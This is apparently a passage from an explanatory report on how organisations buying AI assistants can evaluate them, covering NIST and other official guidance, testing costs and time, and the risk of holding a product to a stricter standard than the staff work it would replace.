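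The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. SI presumably stands for superintelligence. Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI institute uses it for help that AI gives to people who want to cause harm. A seller who reports uplift should say which meaning it intends.

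NIST also runs its own tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July, will grade models on unseen data, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Its ARIA programme combines expert assessments with feedback from human testers under varied conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. These programmes may give buyers more trustworthy scores than sellers do, but neither will use the insurer's letters.

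Official guidance lacks detail where buyers most need it. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build one's own evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents and attempts to break a system's safeguards, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

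### What testing costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that formal compliance with the EU's rules adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each of certain high-risk systems. A large insurer would hardly notice that amount, but it could deter a small company with a modest use for AI.

The time needed for voluntary testing depends mostly on grading. If checking a letter takes ten minutes, 300 drafts take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. If the assistant saves five minutes on each of 50,000 letters a year, it saves about 4,170 hours, enough to make up for the larger test in just over six weeks. A firm that sends 500 letters a year would save about 42 hours in the first year, less than even the smaller test takes. That firm would do better to check every letter before sending it, and to drop the product if checking takes as long as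 writing.

There is little evidence that following a formal procedure leads to better decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its recommendations improves research. It does cite evidence that journals requiring authors to share their data publish more reproducible results, which supports one of its recommendations. Diddee and colleagues checked whether BenchBrowser finds relevant questions, but not whether people who use it choose better products. Someone could test whether a procedure helps by giving a checklist to some purchasing teams but not others, then comparing how well their chosen products performed a year later.

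The individual steps have better support, because experiments have shown the errors they are meant to catch. A checklist can still do harm if it becomes a formality. A manager who sees every box ticked may stop asking whether the 300 cases included any difficult claims.

### The risk of rejecting a useful product

A strict procedure can also lead a buyer to reject a product that would have helped. The insurer might refuse to use the assistant until 3,000 clean cases support its limit of 0.1%. But suppose the graders found three serious errors in the 300 letters that staff wrote without AI. The upper bound on the staff's serious error rate would then be about 2.6%, compared with 1% for the assistant. The insurer would be holding the assistant to a standard that the staff letters it sends every day fail to meet.

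If the assistant and the insurer's current process had the same error rate, one of them would still make all three errors about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the assistant is better. It does show that the insurer should compare the assistant with its current process rather than with perfection.

A buyer can reduce the risk of both trusting a product too much and rejecting a useful one by first using it where errors are easy to correct. For example, an insurer can have its staff review every draft an AI assistant writes, and can regularly check a sample of what the staff send. It then benefits from the assistant while collecting the evidence it would need to relax the review.
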